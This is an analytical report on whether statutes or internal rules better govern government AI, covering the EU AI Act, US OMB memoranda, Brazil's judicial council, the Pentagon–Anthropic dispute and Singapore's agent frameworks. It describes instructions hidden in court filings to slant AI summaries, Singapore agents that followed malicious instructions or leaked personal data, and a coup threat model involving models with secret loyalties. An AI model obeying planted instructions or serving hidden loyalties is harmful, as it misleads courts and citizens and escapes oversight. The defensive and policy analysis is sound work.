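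In June 2023, Time magazine reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act, the statute that goes furthest in regulating governments' AI. In a paper sent to officials in 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them as inherently high-risk, and it gave the most capable models a separate, shorter list of duties. The draft had moved in the direction a supplier had asked for, but the documents do not show that OpenAI caused the change. Other large companies had also lobbied for lighter rules, and legislators may have found the argument persuasive on its merits.

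A less direct example is Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died before Parliament could pass it. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* argues that the bill tied regulation closely to economic development and disproportionately favoured the AI industry, and that this pattern is typical of AI and data laws in many countries. This is an interpretation of the bill's aims, not a record of lobbying. But the federal innovation department drafted the bill, and a ministry that promotes an industry is likely to be sympathetic to that industry's interests. Putting a rule in a statute instead of a directive does not necessarily remove it from the executive's control, because ministries often write the first draft of both.

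Legislation gives opponents of a supplier's request more ways to resist it than internal rules do. Members of the European Parliament who disagreed with OpenAI could propose amendments, speak against its position and vote. When a court's supplier asks for a lower risk rating, the civil society representatives on Brazil's committee can only speak against the request.

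## Do internal rules keep up with AI better than statutes?

One argument for internal rules is that AI changes too quickly for legislation, since the debates and votes that help legislators resist a supplier also take time. This can be tested by counting the months between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and each rule that dealt with generative AI. The table gives these counts, rounded to the nearest month.

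| Instrument | Kind of rule | Date counted | Months after ChatGPT | Start of its main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-24-10 | Internal | Issue, 28 March 2024 | 16 | 1 December 2024 (24 months) |
| EU AI Act | Statute | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 20 | 2 December 2027 for new high-risk systems (60 months) |
| CNJ's Resolution 615 | Internal | Date of the resolution, 11 March 2025 | 27 | July 2025 (31 months); March 2026 for existing projects |
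| OMB's M-25-21 | Internal | Issue, 3 April 2025 | 28 | 3 April 2026 (40 months) |
| US bank model risk guidance | Supervisors' guidance for banks | Revision, 17 April 2026 | 41 | None for generative AI, which it excludes |

Institutions did not clearly adopt internal rules sooner than legislatures adopted statutes. OMB finished its rules four months before the EU finished its statute, but the CNJ finished seven months after the EU. Italy's judicial council adopted its recommendations only two days before the national statute took effect.

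The bigger difference is when the duties began. US agencies had to have safeguards in place two years after ChatGPT appeared, while a European welfare office has five years. But the EU's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, before the CNJ issued its resolution, so the statute was not always slower.

Each of these bodies already had something to build on in November 2022. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the CNJ had its 2020 resolution, and OMB was overdue with a memorandum that Congress had ordered. The table therefore measures how quickly they adapted existing work, and a legislature starting a new bill would probably look slower. Brazil's general AI bill, for example, was still before the Chamber of Deputies when the CNJ issued Resolution 615.

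The slowest instrument in the table, the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, could have been revised at any time without a legislative vote. The OCC left it alone for 29 years, then withdrew it in the bulletin announcing the new bank guidance.

### One memorandum, two deadlines

The history of M-24-10 suggests that how quickly a rule is issued depends more on a superior's attention than on the rule's legal form. The AI in Government Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. GAO put the deadline at 23 September 2021, with a draft for public comment due that June. In November 2023 OMB still had no final memorandum and gave GAO no completion date.

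By then, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 had set a separate deadline. OMB published a draft within weeks. It issued the final version on the day the order required, 150 days after the signing, according to Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024). That was 30 months after the statute's deadline. The guidance was also incomplete. GAO noted in May 2024 that OMB had not given agencies the template for their plans that the act required.

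This is a single case, and ChatGPT's success had made AI a far more urgent subject in 2023 than in 2021. But OMB works for the president, who could ask about the memorandum every week, and nobody in Congress had comparable control over OMB's staff.

### Writing a framework and adding to it

The CNJ set up a working group on generative AI on 30 November 2023, exactly a year after ChatGPT's release. Leal and Trinks, in *Uso da Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário Brasileiro*, describe a group of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers whose tasks included revising the 2020 resolution. The council debated a draft at a three-day public hearing that began on 25 September 2024. The council voted in February 2025, and the new resolution took effect 120 days after its publication in March. The vote came about fifteen months after the working group was set up, and the first binding duties came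 more than nineteen months after, which is not obviously faster than a legislature.

The CNJ revised its draft during that time. The original version barred judges and staff from using chatbots through private subscriptions, but let a committee authorise exceptions. The final text allows private subscriptions wherever a court offers no AI tool suited to judicial work. Roughly a fifth of courts later reported relying on personal accounts, so the original ban would have prohibited a common practice or led people to hide it. The draft also gave the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders one committee seat each. The final resolution gave them two each and added civil society, though without votes. The hearing may have prompted these changes, but comparing the two texts is not enough to prove it.

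The council moved much faster in 2026, when courts found that people were hiding instructions in court filings. Such instructions are meant to steer an AI tool without a human reader noticing. A tool that summarises a claim might then leave out the other side's best argument. The council's decision, CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), cites a labour court in the state of Pará, where the AI system Galileu detected hidden instructions in a claim, raised an alert and blocked the text. A few days later the Superior Court of Justice announced that it had found similar filings and was mapping them in order to seek penalties.

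The national AI committee adopted a technical statement on the problem on 27 May 2026. Thirteen days later, on 9 June, the full council added the matter to that day's agenda and approved it unanimously.

CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) advises courts to treat every filing as untrusted data. Software should separate suspicious passages from the text the model reads, but keep a record of them for investigators. Courts should also check a tool's output before it reaches the user. If a tool meant only for summaries uses the language of a ruling, the software can block the text or send it to a person. The note acknowledges such filters catch leaked secrets better than subtly slanted output. It also warns a judge's review may become a formality in a busy court unless she can see which passages the tool relied on.

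The council could act this quickly because Resolution 615 had already created the committee, given it the job of proposing guidelines, and set out a route from the committee to the full council. The council could also build on Sinapses, and the note proposes adding fields on security to it.

Thirteen days understates how long the response took, because it leaves out the preliminary study that the committee worked from. The council also acted only after people had tried the trick in real cases. The note proposes measures without ordering them. Courts may adapt existing contracts gradually, and the council left binding rules for later. It seems that an institution with a framework in place can issue advice within weeks but needs more than a year to produce a new framework.

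### What speed cost in Washington

An office that can adopt a rule quickly can usually drop it quickly too. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. GAO had counted over 100 requirements for federal agencies in that order. Three days later, Trump signed another order directing OMB to revise M-24-10, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB issued the replacement 70 days after that.

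OMB's memorandum M-24-10 lasted a year and six days. Its safeguards were due on 1 December 2024, so they were in force for about four months. The new memorandum gave agencies another 365 days to document their safeguards, moving the deadline to 3 April 2026, sixteen months after the original date.

The EU also postponed its rules for new high-risk systems by sixteen months, which weakens the claim that statutes offer firm dates and internal rules do not. However, Parliament and the Council had to agree to the EU's postponement, whereas OMB could act without a vote.

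Agencies also had to repeat work. FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* describes the compliance plans they posted in 2024, which were due 180 days after OMB issued M-24-10. OMB withdrew the memorandum about six months after that deadline and gave agencies another 180 days to write new plans. Officials who have seen one set of rules withdrawn have some reason to wait before spending money on the next.

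The change would count as adaptation if OMB had been responding to what AI could do or how agencies used it. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". This reason is connected to the technology and may be correct. But the safeguards had been mandatory for only a few months, too short a time to learn much about their effects, and OMB made the change after a new president took office.

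The content changed less than the dates. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the new memorandum keeps elements similar to the old one but relies on a more flexible, agency-driven model. The memorandum's waiver clause is almost word for word the one in OMB's 2024 text. The loss of notice to individuals was serious, but an agency that had appointed an AI officer, built an inventory and written impact assessments could keep using most of that work.

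Some of this continuity came from Congress. Both memoranda require compliance plans every two years until 2036, because the 2020 act sets that schedule. The act also requires a memorandum, so a president could have the rules loosened but could not lawfully leave agencies without any.

### Models that change faster than the calendar

All of these rules look slow compared with the models they govern. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, so over *m* months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6. The table applies that rate to some of the intervals in this section to illustrate the scale.

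| Interval | Example | Growth in task length at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | CNJ committee's statement to full council approval | 1.1 times |
| 70 days | Order to revise M-24-10, to its replacement | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | One round of US use-case inventories | 10 times |
| 15 months | CNJ working group to the vote on Resolution 615 | 18 times |
| 24 months | One round of US compliance plans | 100 times |

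Task length was growing more slowly when most of these rules were written, so the table is not a historical record. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from earlier in 2026, task length grew only about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate still works out to tenfold a year.

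METR's time horizon trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is harder to say what a tenfold rise means for a government office. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Work inside an organisation is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google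 to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks imply, and that this gap is widening. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Government use of AI has grown more slowly than tenfold a year. US agencies reported 1,241 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022, by GAO's count, and 3,611 for 2025, about three times as many in three years. But these totals don't reflect changes within each use. An agency may list a drafting assistant once and not update the entry while the supplier replaces the model several times. By the end of the year, the tool may be able to handle a whole case file, while the inventory still describes one that rewrites paragraphs.

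OMB requires agencies to update their inventories at least once a year and encourages them to do so continuously. The CNJ's 2024 draft would have required its committee to review the lists of banned, high-risk and low-risk uses annually. Institutions could shorten these intervals, but staff would struggle to follow rules that changed every few months.

It may be more practical to write rules that need less revision. The 2011 bank guidance covered quantitative methods and the CNJ's 2020 resolution dealt mainly with case-management software, so both fitted chatbots badly. Officials find OMB's definition of high-impact AI hard to apply, but it has a better chance of lasting because it depends on the part an AI plays in a decision about someone, not on how the AI works.

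### Combining speed with stability

A legislature can fix the duties that should not change and leave the details to a body that can act faster. The AI in Government Act does this in outline. The act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires the memorandum, lists what it must cover, and requires OMB to update it every two years for ten years. But the act did not protect the individual safeguards in 2025, because it requires OMB only to identify "best practices" on matters such as discrimination.

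Congress could strengthen the design by putting a few safeguards into the act, such as a requirement to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The testing methods and the list of high-impact uses would go in an annex that OMB could amend in weeks. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its list of high-risk uses without a new act, as long as neither Parliament nor the Council objects. The danger is that whoever controls the list also decides where the safeguards apply, and could shorten it until they protect nobody.

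Review dates deal with the opposite problem, a rule that nobody gets round to replacing. Under the CNJ's 2024 draft, the committee would have reported to the full council's first ordinary session each year, and would have had to consider new technologies that might undermine the rules and situations where the rules were not enough. However, an annual review may come eleven months after the change that made it necessary. M-24-10 required agencies to review a risky system at least once a year and also after any significant modification, with new tests each time. An agency using a chatbot would then have to review it whenever the supplier replaced the model or the agency let the chatbot act without a person's approval.

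A review clause also has to specify what happens if nobody carries out the review. OMB's council of chief AI officers will close after five years unless OMB's director extends it. That is reasonable for a committee, but a safeguard that expired this way would give officials a reason to miss the review. The old rule should stay in force until its replacement is ready.

Giving notice before weakening a rule would address what happened in 2025. OMB had published a draft of M-24-10, and OMB (2024) answered the comments, so commenters could see the reasons even when OMB did not adopt their suggestions. When one commenter said the definition of AI was too narrow, for example, OMB replied that it had taken the definition from the 2020 act. But the act requires a public draft only for the first memorandum, so OMB was free to remove safeguards in a later one without consulting anybody.

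Congress could require a public draft and a delay of, say, 60 days before OMB removes a safeguard, while letting new safeguards take effect at once. A security warning like the CNJ's could still go out in thirteen days. The requirement would have to be in a statute, because a new president could revoke an executive order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

The hard part would be deciding what counts as weakening. M-25-21 removed the duty to notify people but formally extended the right of appeal to safety-related systems, so OMB could have described the changes overall as an improvement. Congress could avoid that argument by applying the delay whenever OMB deletes a named duty, whatever it adds elsewhere. This would sometimes keep a bad safeguard in force for two months, but an agency that could not work with it could apply for a waiver.

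## Can internal rules govern frontier AI inside governments?

A rule that sorts AI by purpose will work badly for frontier AI, which has no fixed purpose, even if the institution can amend the rule within weeks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including agents built on them. A department might license one such model for 20,000 staff and list it in its inventory as an office assistant. One official might then use it to shorten a press release, and another to check whether an asylum seeker's story is consistent. Only the second use is likely to be high-impact under OMB's definition, and whoever classified the assistant may not have foreseen it. When the Energy Department relabelled two Copilot tools as not high-impact, it could judge only the uses it expected.

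Rules on human oversight are also hard to apply to agents. The CNJ and OMB wrote theirs mainly for software that produces a draft or a score and then waits for an official, whereas an agent carries on to the next step. Suppose an agent handling permit applications takes 400 steps a day, such as opening a record, emailing an applicant or changing an entry. An official who spent a minute checking each step would need almost seven hours, so she would either do nothing else or start approving steps without reading them. OMB's definition covers AI that serves as a basis for "actions" as well as decisions, so agents are not exempt, but it is hard to say what adequate oversight of them would be.

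Governments buy frontier models from a handful of companies, so one supplier's update can change how tools behave in dozens of agencies on the same day. Some of the most consequential uses are also secret, so they can't be scrutinized by the journalists and litigants who exposed several of the breaches in civilian agencies. US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance because it was changing so quickly, but a government that already relies on it in military operations can't leave it out of its rules.

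### Weapons and secret systems

M-25-21 excludes national security systems, which are broadly those used for intelligence work, military command or weapons. The exclusion depends on the system, not the model, so the same language model could be subject to the minimum practices in a veterans' hospital but exempt from them in an intelligence database.

In a footnote, OMB refers agencies to other policies for these systems, including the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles. The footnote omits the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for national security AI. That framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The footnote only gives examples, so the omission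 did not repeal the framework. But an official who relied on the footnote to find the current rules would not have learned of these prohibitions.

The footnote does list the main US rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard does not require a person to approve every shot, and a commander might meet it by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kind of target.

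Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators must have adequate training and controls they can readily understand, and that the department must test both hardware and software. On paper, the review is a stronger check than civilian agencies have, because the Pentagon's reviewers can withhold approval, while the independent reviewer of a civilian tool can only comment. But the Pentagon's reviewers all serve in the department whose weapons they review.

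The directive also rules out less than its reputation suggests. When the department published the 2023 version, the official in charge of the policy told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The president can order the department to rewrite the directive, and he did so in 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. An annual review is a reasonable way to meet the stated aim of keeping pace with AI, but the memorandum also directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum,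 Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

CSIS makes a good case that the definition needs work. Its analysts argue that a weapon system now includes the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to attack, as well as the drone that strikes. A frontier model in an operations centre could narrow 5,000 possible targets to 20, and an officer could then approve all 20 in a few minutes. Because a person approved each strike, the current definition may not count any part of that chain as an autonomous weapon, even though the model did most of the selecting. The officer is in the same position as the recruiter who reads only the files that the software recommends. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours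 a more modest update, and notes that the directive's definitions had already featured in a public dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That supplier was Anthropic, whose Claude models the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) began using in military operations in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length, says that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

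In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Hegseth publicly told the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defense contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and prohibited other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The order allowed up to 180 days for the removal. Anthropic argued that it was contradictory for the department to treat Claude as a security risk while requiring the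 company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

The Pentagon's case was about reliability. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Commanders cannot plan around a tool that its supplier might withdraw. Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates this uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for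 either of the disputed purposes.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch, and suggested that the episode with the contractor came from a misunderstanding. It argued that the designation was retaliation for its refusal and its public position on AI safety, and that the law was not meant for a supplier that openly states its terms. Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, so the company sued in two courts and got different results.

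| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March 2026 while the case continued | Left in force on 8 April 2026 while the case continued |
| Main ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

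The California judge found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Washington judges did not dispute that conclusion under the first statute, but they were applying a second statute that defines risk more broadly.

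The two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but they read the 2018 act to cover the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. They also thought the absence of a kill switch was irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress meant deception and not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

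The 2018 act gave a right to notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but the department skipped this step on grounds of urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic received the department's materials two weeks later, responded and lost. A claimant who complained about a missing impact assessment would get much the same answer. Even a statutory procedure can therefore fail to protect anyone if the court asks only whether following it would have changed the result.

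On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, and the second designation stands until a court decides otherwise. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

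### Policy, contract or statute?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who should set limits on military AI than about any planned use. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the final say. If it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the prohibitions on those uses would have had little practical effect.

That objection has force, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company can change its terms for commercial reasons that voters never hear about. Anthropic had already loosened its terms once for national security customers. A contract also binds only the company that signs it, so a government can avoid the limits by buying from a competitor. A supplier usually can't see how its model is used on a classified network, so it may have to rely on the customer's word.

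Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law sets the limits, so gaps in the law matter more. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the detailed requirements for review, testing and human judgment are in Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. The Constitution and several statutes restrict how agencies collect information about Americans, but they place fewer limits on what a model may infer by combining records that agencies already hold or can buy. A person would need months to assemble a profile of one citizen from such records, which used to limit surveillance in practice even where the law did not. A frontier model could do it for millions. Where the law sets no limit, the department's current policy determines what the clause allows.

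Contract terms still have an advantage over an internal policy because the government can't change them alone. Either side can refuse the deal. The Supply Chain Security Act upsets this balance if a supplier's refusal can lead to a designation that also affects its business with other contractors. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the department used this rarely invoked statute when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller supplier, unsure whether it could survive such a dispute, might have signed.

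A statute would avoid most of these problems. It would bind every supplier and every future secretary, and elected legislators would have voted for it. It would also protect suppliers, because a company that refused to help break the law would not be imposing its own preferences on the armed forces. Congress could, for example, forbid agencies to use AI to build profiles of Americans in bulk without a warrant, and leave testing methods for weapons to the directive. Civilian AI could be governed the same way, with fixed duties in statute and adjustable details in internal rules.

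So far Congress has relied largely on reporting requirements. The annual defence acts it passed in 2023 and 2024 require the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements matter because so little information in this field is public. But if the committees learned that the directive had been weakened, Congress would still need to pass a law to reverse the change, and would probably need the president's signature.

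### Singapore's rules for agents

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the state, has published one of the most detailed schemes for governing AI agents, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes it. The framework classifies an agent by what it can do, such as run code, search the internet, send official letters or make payments, so it can apply even when nobody knows in advance what staff will ask the agent to do.

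A team starts by listing the agent's capabilities, components (such as the language model and memory) and design (such as who can give it access to files). It then looks these up in a central register of risks. Each entry in the register combines a source, a way of failing and a type of harm. For example, an agent with internet access might follow hidden instructions on a malicious website. The team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops any that fall below its organisation's thresholds. For the rest, the register recommends controls at three levels: those the team must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and best practices for high-risk systems. Finally, the team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

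Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Searches the web and writes a report | Writes and launches simple web apps for people who can't program |
| Risks that could apply | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum ratings for impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Risks left to control | 10 | 25 |

The Researcher's ten risks lead to 17 controls. Vibe Coder has more risks left, partly because it can do more and partly because its imaginary owner is more cautious and uses a lower threshold for likelihood. The second reason is a weakness, because a team in a hurry could shorten its list by raising a threshold, much as an American agency can avoid the minimum practices by relabelling a tool. Because a risk must pass both thresholds, the Researcher's owner would drop a risk with the maximum impact and a likelihood of 3. For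 agents with access to important government systems, unlikely disasters may matter most. An organisation could fix this by keeping every risk above a certain impact, however unlikely.

Khoo and colleagues want a central team to check what developers declare, which would help with both problems. They leave it to future research to test whether the listed controls work.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and digital development regulator, IMDA, describes how GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third, Claude Code, in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, only on non-critical systems that held less data, and without connections to outside tools. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, reports that GovTech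 used this phase to build central logging and monitoring, test its defences against attack, and reduce the burden on the people approving the agents' actions.

GovTech and other Singaporean agencies also tested Google agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. One helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as information to pass on. In a separate test, some agents followed malicious instructions to open arbitrary web pages. The agencies' published account of these faults is more useful evidence than a form stating that testing has taken place.

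Singapore next plans to create a registry of AI agents for its 150,000 public officers. The registry will record who owns each agent and what it does, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). It is part of a suite of tools that some officers were testing in June 2026, and GovTech planned a wider release later that year. The suite could stop agents from deleting files, emailing people outside the government or writing to too many recipients at once.

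Software can block actions that a memorandum can only forbid. If Singapore's officers can run agents only through the official suite, no agent will go unregistered, and none will email a stranger because someone forgot the policy. IMDA recommends such built-in limits over written instructions to the agent, especially for risky actions. It also suggests measuring how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they approve them, since a reviewer who approves every proposal within seconds is probably not reading them. An auditor could learn more from these two figures than from most fields in a US inventory.

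However, an official with the right access can change a built-in limit in minutes, without a vote, a gazette notice or a public draft. Who has that access matters a great deal if the limits are meant to protect the public from the government, and not just from careless staff.

### When the issuer is the danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst case. It starts from the fact that leaders have always needed other people's help to seize or abuse power. A president who wants to jail opponents needs police officers to arrest them, clerks to process the paperwork and soldiers who will not intervene. Any of these people can refuse, stall, resign or call a journalist. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

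If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever was at the top, a leader would need far less cooperation. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into a model that many institutions then adopt, or that a small group could gain sole access to models much stronger than anyone else's. They propose rules that AI systems should follow the law, that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

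How worrying this is depends on how much of the state's work AI can take over, and policing and military work are harder to automate than paperwork. No government has yet replaced its police or army with machines, but even partial replacement would make a leader less constrained. A leader who needs 500 willing people to carry out an illegal order, rather than 50,000, can find them more easily and is more likely to keep the plan secret. The risk also depends on AI being more obedient than people, which is not certain, because suppliers train their models to refuse some requests. A leader would have to find a supplier willing to cooperate or remove those refusals.

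Human staff are not a reliable check either. In the Walumba Lumba case, Home Office officials went along with a secret detention policy. An AI agent that compared each detention with the published policy and reported any conflict would have served the prisoners better than those officials did.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them any rights. They want to avoid "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law whenever that served their users' interests.

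This proposal should in principle be acceptable to a government that demands "any lawful use", since an agent that refuses only illegal orders leaves every lawful use available. But someone has to decide what is lawful. If the agent defers to the government's lawyers, a leader needs only one compliant lawyer to get an illegal order carried out. If the agent interprets the law itself, it may misread a statute and refuse a legitimate order in an emergency, so commanders would have the same worry about reliability that the Pentagon raised about Claude. Under the majority's reading of the Supply Chain Security Act, a supplier that trains a model to refuse illegal orders is also shaping the product in a way that could deny its function, and the majority considered good motives irrelevant.

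The best compromise may be for the agent to refuse only in clear cases, such as an order to falsify election results or ignore a court's judgment, and to report doubtful orders to an independent official and wait before acting on them. Even this would not prevent many abuses, because much of what a government might do to its opponents, such as selectively auditing their taxes, can look lawful when each decision is considered alone.

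An internal rule could require agencies to use only AI agents that follow the law. It would be useful against a corrupt manager or an overzealous unit, because their superiors would have reason to enforce it. It would not restrain the leader who issued it, who could withdraw it once it became inconvenient. The rule would therefore fail when it was needed against that leader, a problem that does not arise with most of the threats that civilian AI policies address.

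A ministry cannot withdraw a statute the way it can withdraw its own internal rules, but someone or something still has to carry the statute out. When a court orders a ministry to release a prisoner, someone has to open the door. If software controls the door and the ministry controls the software, enforcing the judgment depends on the ministry's cooperation. Legislators who write rules for government AI agents therefore need to consider who can change an agent's instructions or replace its underlying model, as well as what the agent may do.

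Armed forces have long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody can carry out certain steps alone. A statute could apply the same idea to powerful government AI agents. Changing their core limits would require approval from a second official whom the first can't dismiss, and the system would automatically send a record of each change to an inspector with the necessary security clearance. This would be a good use of the entrenchment that Magill describes, but it would also slow legitimate changes, including urgent security fixes.

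Legislators could also reserve some jobs for people, such as making arrests, guarding prisoners and certifying election results. This would preserve the old check directly, without depending on anyone's ability to train a model well. But it would be expensive, and the savings from automation would grow every year, so the law would also have to fund these jobs.
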